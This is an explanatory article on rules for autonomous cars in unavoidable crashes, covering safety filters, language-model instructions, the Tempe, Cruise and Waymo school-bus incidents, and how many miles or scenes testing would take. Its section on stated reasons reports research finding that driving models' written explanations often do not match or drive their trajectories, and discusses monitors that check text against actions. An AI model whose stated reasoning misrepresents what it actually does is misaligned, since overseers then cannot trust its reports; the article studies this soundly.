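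The layer can also approve only trajectories that the network proposes. Suppose the car can hit either a pedestrian ahead or a parked van to the right. If training has taught the network to brake in lane in every emergency, the layer will have no trajectory towards the van to approve, and the car will hit the pedestrian even though the rule puts people before property. To prevent this, engineers could have a conventional planner add a few trajectories in an emergency.

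Conditions written for normal traffic can make a crash worse. A check against traffic law might reject a trajectory that crosses a solid line, even if crossing it is the only way to miss a child. Neither of Waymo's posts explains whether the layer relaxes such conditions in an emergency, or what the car does if every trajectory leads to a collision. A car with such a check can also still break traffic law, as Waymo's recall over stopped school buses showed.

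A filter of this kind could not enforce the German and EU bans on weighing people by personal characteristics, because it checks only the car's trajectory and not what led the network to produce it. The network could produce the same trajectory, passing closer to the older of two pedestrians, in response to their ages or to the position of a lamp post.

### Written instructions to a language model

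If a car contains a vision-language model, the easiest way to write the rule would be to add a sentence to the model's instructions, such as "If a collision is unavoidable, brake in your lane and never steer towards a person." A regulator could read this without knowing any programming, but the sentence would enforce very little by itself, because the model has to apply it correctly and in time, and the rest of the software has to act on the result.

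Time is the most obvious problem. Waymo found that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness, so it uses its own model only for high-level hints. Elluswamy would let Tesla's network reason in words only when the situation requires it, because doing so constantly would cause too much delay. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in a second, so if the model took that long to produce an output, the car would have almost reached a pedestrian who had been 15 metres ahead.

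An instruction might do more good before a crash becomes unavoidable, for instance by making the car slow down near a school. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a way to test this. It has a vision-language model decide whether to overtake a cyclist where passing is prohibited, with and without human reasons such as safety, legality and efficiency in the model's instructions. It then varies the oncoming traffic, whether there is a vehicle behind, and how urgent the passenger's trip is, to measure how much the decision depends on each.

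### How language-based models answer dilemmas

Without a specific instruction, models give different answers about whom to protect. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave driving dilemmas to a range of general-purpose models and classified their answers as egoist, altruist or utilitarian. Roughly, egoist answers put the car's occupants first, altruist answers put other people first, and utilitarian answers minimise total harm. The table shows some of the results.

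| Model | Egoist | Altruist | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The two Qwen models differ mainly in size, but the smaller one usually protected the car's occupants and the larger one almost always minimised harm. All five models are old by the standards of 2026, and none of them was driving. Still, a manufacturer that replaces one model with another could unintentionally reverse how its cars respond to a dilemma.

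*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a language model's size is related to how closely its judgments agree with people's. It compared models with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about crash dilemmas. The relationship held even after accounting for model family and reasoning ability. But agreeing with the public is a different goal from following a rule. The Moral Machine measured how age and social status affect people's choices, and German and EU law would not let a car use such preferences.

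A model that gives acceptable answers to written scenarios may answer differently when shown an image. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that images can shift moral choices and get past safety training that works for text. An engineer who tested the instruction only with written scenarios would miss this.

The opposite failure is that the model answers without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models on driving questions and found that they often relied on patterns in the wording. They made confident decisions even with no image, and changing the weather in the scene had little effect. A model like this, if instructed to protect pedestrians, could give a reasonable-sounding answer about a pedestrian who isn't in the scene.

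### Whether stated reasons match actions

A model may interpret the instruction and the road scene correctly and write, "I will brake and stay in my lane," yet steer the car differently. Researchers have tested for this mismatch in vision-language-action models, which describe the scene or give a reason in words and then produce a trajectory.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons the models generated and let them continue from the altered text. For example, they might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and leave the camera images alone. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, so that a reaction to wording alone would not count as a response to the new meaning. Then they compared the remaining shift in the trajectory with the shift from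 blanking out the cameras.

They also checked unedited output. Whenever a model wrote that it would go left or right, they recorded which side its trajectory ended on. Three of the models took both tests on the same set of real driving events:

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision, compared with blanking the cameras | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
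| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's trajectory usually matched the text it generated, but changing that text had little effect on the trajectory. Deleting the text changed the trajectory more than twice as much as rewriting the decision in it. The most likely explanation is that the same camera images and driving data shape both the text and the trajectory, so the two agree without one causing the other. An inspector who repeatedly saw them match in tests could wrongly conclude that the car would follow a new instruction.

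Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text, but it moved in its stated direction less often than chance. The measurement may explain part of this, because on a road that curves left, a car that nudges right within its lane can still end up to the left of where it started. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of only one centimetre apart, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA on another dataset, so the stated direction carried almost no information about where the car would go.

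*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested instructions closer to those an engineer might write for an emergency. For the same scene, it inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard. The driving models produced nearly identical trajectories each time, as long as they had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The study concludes that these models generate text alongside the trajectory and do not use that text to plan it. The results of Manalu and colleagues do not support so strong a claim about Alpamayo-1.5, but both studies suggest that written instructions are a weak way to control these cars.

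Training may strengthen the link. Alpamayo-1.5, which had gone through reinforcement learning that the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had not, reacted more consistently to changes of meaning. *Commit2Drive* describes other attempts, including one that trains a planner on simulated alternative futures so that it follows language instructions. These results all come from research models, and neither Tesla nor Waymo has published a comparable test of its own network. Elluswamy says engineers can ask Tesla's network in plain language why it made a decision, and that such outputs give some guarantees about safety, but the research gives reason to doubt those guarantees until someone tests them.

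A monitor could compare the text with the trajectory while the car is driving and reject a mismatch. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains why this is difficult. The text refers to the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the trajectory is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to work out which coordinates would count as yielding. If it found a mismatch just before a crash, there would also be no time to run the model again, so the car would most likely fall back on a simple emergency action that an engineer had written by hand.

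## How hand-written emergency rules behaved in situations nobody foresaw

Self-driving cars have already used hand-written emergency rules on public roads, and a few of these rules have failed badly enough that American investigators, or the companies themselves, published how they worked. A test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, a robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco, and robotaxis in several cities drove past stopped school buses. None of these rules ranked people, but each failed in a situation that engineers had not fully described to the software.

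### A rule for unavoidable crashes in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving approached at about 45 mph with a test operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

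| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
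| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering no longer possible; hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Slow down gradually and sound an alert |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software mispredicted her path because it discarded her earlier positions whenever her classification changed, and so lost the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not programmed it to allow from the start for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict this only from her movement, if it tracked her for long enough under the same label.

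Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to handle jaywalkers, but it did not prepare its software to do so.

Uber's engineers had also written a procedure for emergencies. They defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, a quantity engineers call jerk. The software then followed these steps:

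1. Hold back braking for one second, while it checks that the danger is real and looks for another path, or the operator takes over.
2. If the danger remains and braking within the two limits can prevent the collision, brake up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits cannot prevent the collision, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The third step is an explicit rule for an unavoidable crash. It applies equally to a person and a parked van, and contains no instruction about whom to hit. Under this rule, the car would not brake fully just to make an impact less severe.

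Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, other vehicles had run into Uber's test cars from behind. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software didn't alert her when the one-second delay began, and she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes.

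### What the delay and the limits cost

The recorded speeds allow rough estimates of how much each part of the procedure mattered. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The estimates assume that the brakes responded exactly as commanded and that Herzberg was still in front of the car when it reached that point.

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
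|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| One-second delay, then 7 m/s² immediately | 37 mph |
| No delay, braking up to 7 m/s² with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| No delay, braking up to 7 m/s² with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |

The third step on its own made a difference of only about 2 mph, because by the time it applied, the delay had used up nearly all the time in which braking could have helped. Removing only the delay would not have been enough either, because the limit on jerk meant the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force. The engineers had to change both the delay and the jerk limit to get a large improvement. At 23 mph, Herzberg's risk of dying would have been several times lower.

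The third step could have done far more harm in a slightly different crash. If the software had detected the danger one second earlier, the delay would have ended 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car would then have slowed gently when hard braking was still useful. The NTSB concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The car already had a simpler system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

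### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

The emergency rule in San Francisco applied after the collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane, and oncoming traffic then trapped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later, dragging her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

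Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why. A program called the Collision Detection Subsystem controlled what the car did after a crash. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was, such as the front or side, and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software classified this collision as a side impact and so commanded the car to pull over, although the car had hit the woman with its front bumper and she was underneath it.

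In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman traced the software's error by combining the timelines in two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from lawyers and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software used tracking data from just before an impact to work out what kind of impact it was. It had stopped tracking the woman continuously two seconds before the car hit her, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. At such close range, the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

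Because of a location error, the software also did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. So the manoeuvre would have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car.

Accounts differ on whether the first impact was unavoidable. When Cruise published the reports, it said that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent found that the car could have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent also found that the car could not have predicted the accident. Both findings can be true, because a car can react in time to something it did not predict.

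Koopman criticizes the software more strongly. Nearly five seconds before the impact, its predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that possibility. The car had been prepared to avoid hitting people itself, but not for another vehicle throwing a person into its path. Staff described tracking her through such an event as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the car had recently tracked a pedestrian who was then hit and lost from view, and that this should have been reason enough not to move again until a remote operator had looked.

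Two cruder responses worked better than the one that depended on classifying the collision. The car braked before the impact because its software treated any object in the road ahead as a possible vulnerable road user. Later, the woman's body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response to the slip, without needing to recognise that a person was underneath. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

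### Stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are common, and the law on them is simple. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

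The cause was a feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains that a car waiting for a bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then move off to clear the road.

This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions led cars to classify themselves as obstructing buses that had stopped to load children. Goodall warned that hand-written rules would conflict. In this case, the feature conflicted with the law only because the software's prediction was wrong.

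The filing doesn't say whether engineers wrote the feature as code or trained the cars to behave that way. The feature may combine both, since neural networks generate much of Waymo's driving. The school bus case is therefore a weaker example of a hand-written rule than the procedures in Tempe and San Francisco, although Waymo could still state in a sentence what the feature was supposed to do and what it did instead.

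### After the fix

Waymo found the cause in October 2025 and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated cars no longer prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and reported that no collisions had resulted. It believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

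The Austin school district complained that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November. Old software cannot explain another violation on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions.

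In a later case, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had responded correctly until a person gave it a false description of the scene, so changing the priority between two rules could not have prevented the error. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

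In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

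Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix did not stop the violations, but that majority is little evidence of whether it reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after that. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout and the weekly rate had not changed, about 85% of them would have come after the fix. A bare majority would be compatible with a fall of about 80% in the weekly rate. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total.

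### What each rule needed to know

In all three cases the software roughly followed its rules but applied them to a wrong description of the situation. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported no fault during the trip. Uber's software classified a woman on foot as a bicycle or an unknown object, Cruise's recorded a side impact when a person was under the car, and Waymo's classified a bus picking up children as an obstructed bus.

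Some of these errors were failures to recognise something the engineers had provided for. Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but did not put Herzberg in it. Other errors occurred because the programmers had left out a possibility. Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, and Cruise's software did not account for a collision between two other road users. Better sensors would help with the first kind of error but not the second.

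A rule on whom to harm would have to work from the same descriptions, and it would need them to be more detailed. If Uber had added a rule that put pedestrians before everyone else, it would not have protected Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In San Francisco, a rule would have had to compare the woman with someone on another path while the software was losing track of her. The responses that worked best there depended only on detecting that something was in the way or that a wheel was slipping.

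That is evidence for Davnall's and Hölzer's preference for braking as the default, although braking was not enough in San Francisco, where the dangerous decision came after the car had stopped. A rule to stay stopped until a person had checked would have been better there, but it would also have left cars standing in traffic after every harmless bump, which Cruise had been trying to avoid.

### Finding and repairing a stated rule

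Defenders of written rules can use the same cases to argue that when a written rule is wrong, people can find it, trace failures to it and change it. The NTSB could describe the one-second delay and the rule against emergency braking when it could not prevent a crash, explain what each did in Tempe, and criticise those design choices. Goodall argued that risk weights have the same advantage over neural networks.

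Uber's repairs were specific too. It removed the delay, had the car brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, and did not hit her.

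Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The faulty subsystem had been in its driverless software for two years. Cruise then changed it and reported that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known violation to the end of its update.

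This is a real advantage, but it came late in Uber's case. Anyone who had read the third step before the crash could have objected to it, but the NTSB criticized it only after Herzberg had died. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants manufacturers to state in advance what their cars will do in exceptional situations, including around school buses, and to demonstrate it to regulators. Published rules would at least give outsiders a chance to object before someone is hurt.

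A repair can also fix only part of the problem. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That is weak evidence about the danger of false alarms at 45 mph, the speed for which it had accepted the delay. Cruise's update addressed how its software classified the collision, but Koopman thinks the company also needed to change how its cars anticipate danger around them and when they may move after a crash. Waymo removed one reason its cars passed school buses, but they still passed some afterward.

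The feature that made Waymo's cars drive on had been harmless until engineers changed a different part of the software, which predicts intentions. A written rule can stay the same and still start to produce different behaviour when the predictions it relies on change. If a company had a carefully approved rule on whom to harm, it would have to check the rule again after every such update.

A known fault can take time to fix. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a remedy and had restricted freeway driving. That was a sensible precaution, but a company can't do the same for unavoidable crashes, which can happen on any road.

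### Three cases chosen because they failed

These three failures don't show how often emergency rules succeed, because nobody publishes an investigation when a rule stops a car in time. There have been other failures too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The closest available figure to a failure rate is Cruise's estimate of one dangerous recurrence in 10 million to 100 million miles, which covers a single fault. For a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did according to NHTSA in October 2025, that would mean one recurrence every 5 to 50 weeks.

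The cases also don't show whether written rules work better or worse than a learned driving model. Nobody has tested a learned model in the same situations in Tempe or San Francisco, and it might have done better or worse. Learned software was also partly responsible for what happened. The Cruise car kept accelerating while the woman was crossing its lane because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The Tempe car was a 2018 prototype that relied on a human to catch its mistakes, so its failure is weak evidence about what an engineer could write now.

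None of the cars had to choose between two people. Uber's rule covered an unavoidable crash but did not depend on who was in front, Cruise's rule took effect after the impact, and Waymo's cars hit nobody. A rule that ranked people could fail in ways these did not. For instance, if the software misclassified the person ahead, the car could steer into someone who had been safe.

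## Whether such a rule could be tested before use

A manufacturer would want to find such a failure before its cars reached public roads. The obvious test is to drive the car until it faces the choice, which is practical only if the choice comes up often enough.

### How often a car has to choose

Nobody appears to have published a count of crashes in which a driver, human or automated, had two harmful options and enough control to choose between them. Crash reports don't record what else a vehicle could have hit, so investigators would have to reconstruct which other paths were open and who was on them.

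The available estimates of how often a driver or automated car must choose whom to harm are impressions rather than counts. Goodall writes that most people have trouble recalling a driving incident that felt like a real ethical decision, and that such decisions rarely had fatal consequences. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, consider it unlikely that automated cars will face forced choices. Templeton guessed that one would occur every 100 billion miles. Keeling rejects the inference from rarity to irrelevance, which he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument", but his reply concerns what trolley cases are useful for and gives no estimate of how often they occur.

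Truck drivers come closest to facing the choice regularly. When a car drifts into a truck's lane, the truck driver can brake, which may not save the person in the car, or steer off the road and risk rolling over. *Endangering yourself to save another* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 24 people a year in Finland kill themselves in motor vehicles, most of them by driving a car into a heavy vehicle. Other drivers cross the centre line because they have fallen asleep or become ill. These figures include crashes in which the truck driver had no time to react and leave out those in which the truck driver went into the ditch and everyone lived, so they don't show how often drivers face the dilemma.

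By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, or one every 11.3 million miles. That is a rough upper limit on the rate of such crashes that involved a choice between two people, since it assumes that all 24 did, and the true number could easily be zero.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) suggests why crashes that call for such a rule might be rare. The company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and ran 91 simulations in which its software replaced one of the drivers. In the 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, the software avoided every crash. In the other 39, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe, all of them at intersections where a vehicle turned across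 its path. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind. These results support Chatham's view that a well-driven car seldom gets into such situations, though they come from the company's own simulation of crashes in a single city. Waymo does not report whether, in the crashes that remained, the car could have hit a different person instead.

### How many miles would be enough

Suppose an event happens at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving one mile without it is $1-\lambda$, and the chance of driving $n$ miles without it is $(1-\lambda)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda n}$ when $\lambda$ is small. If a fleet drives $n$ miles and the event never happens, either the rate is below $\lambda$ or the fleet was lucky. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet has to drive far enough to bring the probability of such luck down to $1-C$:

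$$e^{-\lambda n} = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = -\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

For 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between events, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3. For 99%, it has to drive about 4.6 times that distance.

Bryant Walker Smith made an early calculation of this kind, which Goodall used in 2014 to show that no one could yet claim automated cars were safer than human drivers. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives a fuller calculation.

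| | Event | Average distance between events | Confidence | Miles needed without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | A vehicle is involved in a fatal crash | 65 million miles | 99% | 300 million |
| Kalra and Paddock | A person dies in a crash | 92 million miles | 95% | 275 million |

The results are similar partly by coincidence, because Smith counted more frequent events but required more confidence. At 95% confidence, his figure would be about 195 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover their distance. The fleet would have to drive much further if people died during the test, because estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

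In August 2026 Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles, so a single company has now reached the range of these estimates, although the comparison makes its fleet look slightly better than it should. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's total, however, covers many versions of its software. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, while the human rates cover all US roads.

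For a rule on whom to harm, the event to rule out is a dilemma in which the car breaks the rule. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the car breaks it in fewer than one dilemma in ten. The rate $\lambda$ is then a tenth of the frequency of dilemmas. Nobody knows that frequency, so the table uses three assumed values: the upper limit from Waymo's crashes, Templeton's guess, and one in a billion miles, which is about midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

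| Assumed frequency of dilemmas | Expected number in 200 million miles | Miles needed without a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| One in 11.3 million miles | 18 | 340 million |
| One in 1 billion miles | 0.2 | 30 billion |
| One in 100 billion miles | 0.002 | 3 trillion |

On the middle assumption, the fleet would need to drive 30 billion miles, 150 times the distance that Waymo reported in August. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace 30 billion would take 150 years. Three trillion miles is about what all Americans drive in a year. Even the most favourable row rules out testing before use, because the fleet would have to carry passengers through 340 million miles of traffic to get the result. Testers therefore have to create the dilemmas themselves.

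### How many scenes there are to test

A tester might describe an unavoidable crash with ten features: the car's speed, the road surface, the light, what is following behind, and the distance, type and movement of one person ahead and another to the side. If each feature has only four possible values, there are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

different scenes. This is manageable. At ten seconds per simulation, 1,000 computers would finish in about three hours. But with 20 features the number rises to about 1.1 trillion, and the same computers would need almost 350 years.

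Ten features is a small number. The German VVM Project checked 12,997 urban crashes for 166 factors associated with danger. If each factor is either present or absent, there are about $10^{50}$ combinations, and the crashes covered at most 12,997 of them. Most of the rest could never occur, but nobody has a list of the ones that could.

Four values are also too few for some features. For the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, a 7% difference in grip reversed which path was safer, and a test with four road surfaces, from dry to icy, would not detect a change that small.

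Software testers often reduce such numbers by testing every pair of values together at least once. With ten features of four values each, a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover every pair. The method finds faults that need two conditions, such as a wet road and a cyclist. It can easily miss a fault like the one in Tempe, which needed several conditions at once.

### What a passed test says about the next scene

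Suppose a tester draws 299 of the 1,048,576 scenes at random and the car follows the rule in all of them. By the same reasoning as for miles, the tester can be 95% confident that the car breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of the scenes, but 1% is still more than 10,000 scenes. The result applies only to scenes drawn in the same way, and real crashes may differ considerably from the ones the tester thought of.

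Reading hand-written code can sometimes show that a test in one scene is also evidence about other scenes. For example, if the code has a single branch for the case where every trajectory ends in a collision, and that branch commands full braking, a reader can see that every scene that reaches the branch gets the same command, so testing it in one scene is evidence about all of them.

A learned driving model has no explicit code branches for an engineer to inspect, because the same numerical parameters determine its behaviour in every scene. Nothing guarantees that it will behave alike in a tested scene and a slightly different one, and an engineer usually cannot tell in advance which differences will affect its behaviour. A car that brakes for a pedestrian at 48 and 52 km/h will probably brake at 50, but its response to a new combination of rain, low sun and a person carrying a large mirror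 is harder to predict. Unavoidable crashes are especially likely to be new to the model because, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes, crashes are rare in training data.

Written code has less of an advantage in a whole car than on paper. The emergency branch runs only if the perception and prediction programs describe the scene correctly, and in Tempe and San Francisco they did not. Rules also affect one another. A program with 50 rules has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and checking each rule separately tests none of these combinations. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because a change in one program altered when a feature elsewhere took effect. Waymo now describes the industry's early arrangement of many specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale.

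### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to what the car does. The alternative is to replay a recording, in which they do whatever they originally did. If the car brakes in a replay, the van behind may drive straight through it, because the car didn't brake in the recording.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) shows how the two methods combine. When a test driver had taken over from the software, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and checked whether it would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded position. In some cases, Waymo also had to model how the other person would have reacted to get a realistic result. It used the software version that had been in the car at the time, because newer versions had already benefited from lessons learned in those events and would have given misleading results. Anyone testing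 a rule on whom to harm would need the same precaution, because a network can do well on dilemmas from its training data and badly on others.

Testers can simulate a crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and rerun all their simulations after every update. This can show that a car breaks a rule in a particular simulated scene, or that an update changed what the car does there. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such comparison, in which a new release braked earlier and slowed down where the old one would have passed. The new release had more simulated collisions than the old one but still met Waymo's criteria.

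The same paper contains a rare measurement of how incomplete such a collection can be. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which its car was responding to somebody else's action and found that 106 of them (25%) were of kinds missing from its scenario database, which it then added. Waymo had a very large amount of driving data when it built the database, and it was looking for ordinary conflicts, not dilemmas.

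Testers also need something to compare the car with. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. They ran the software and the model driver through 16 conflicts based on the fatal crashes in Chandler, leaving out those in which, as Waymo explains, another vehicle hits the car from behind. The software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. This comparison works because everybody agrees that fewer collisions and injuries are better, but testers have no model of a driver who always chooses the right person to hit.

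### Making rare crashes common

If dilemmas occur once in a billion miles, simulating ordinary traffic is a poor way to find them. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, which at that rate would contain a few dozen dilemmas.

Testers can instead make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose one scene in 10,000 has ice on the road. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, a tester would expect to see ice once. If the tester puts ice in one scene out of ten, 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes will be icy, and each failure on ice counts as a thousandth of a failure because ice was 1,000 times too common. If the car fails in 50 of the icy scenes, the estimated rate is five failures on ice per million ordinary scenes.

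The correction requires knowing how common ice is on real roads. Nobody knows how common dilemmas are, so a tester can use this method to estimate how often a car breaks the rule once it is in a dilemma, but not how many people those violations would affect over a billion miles.

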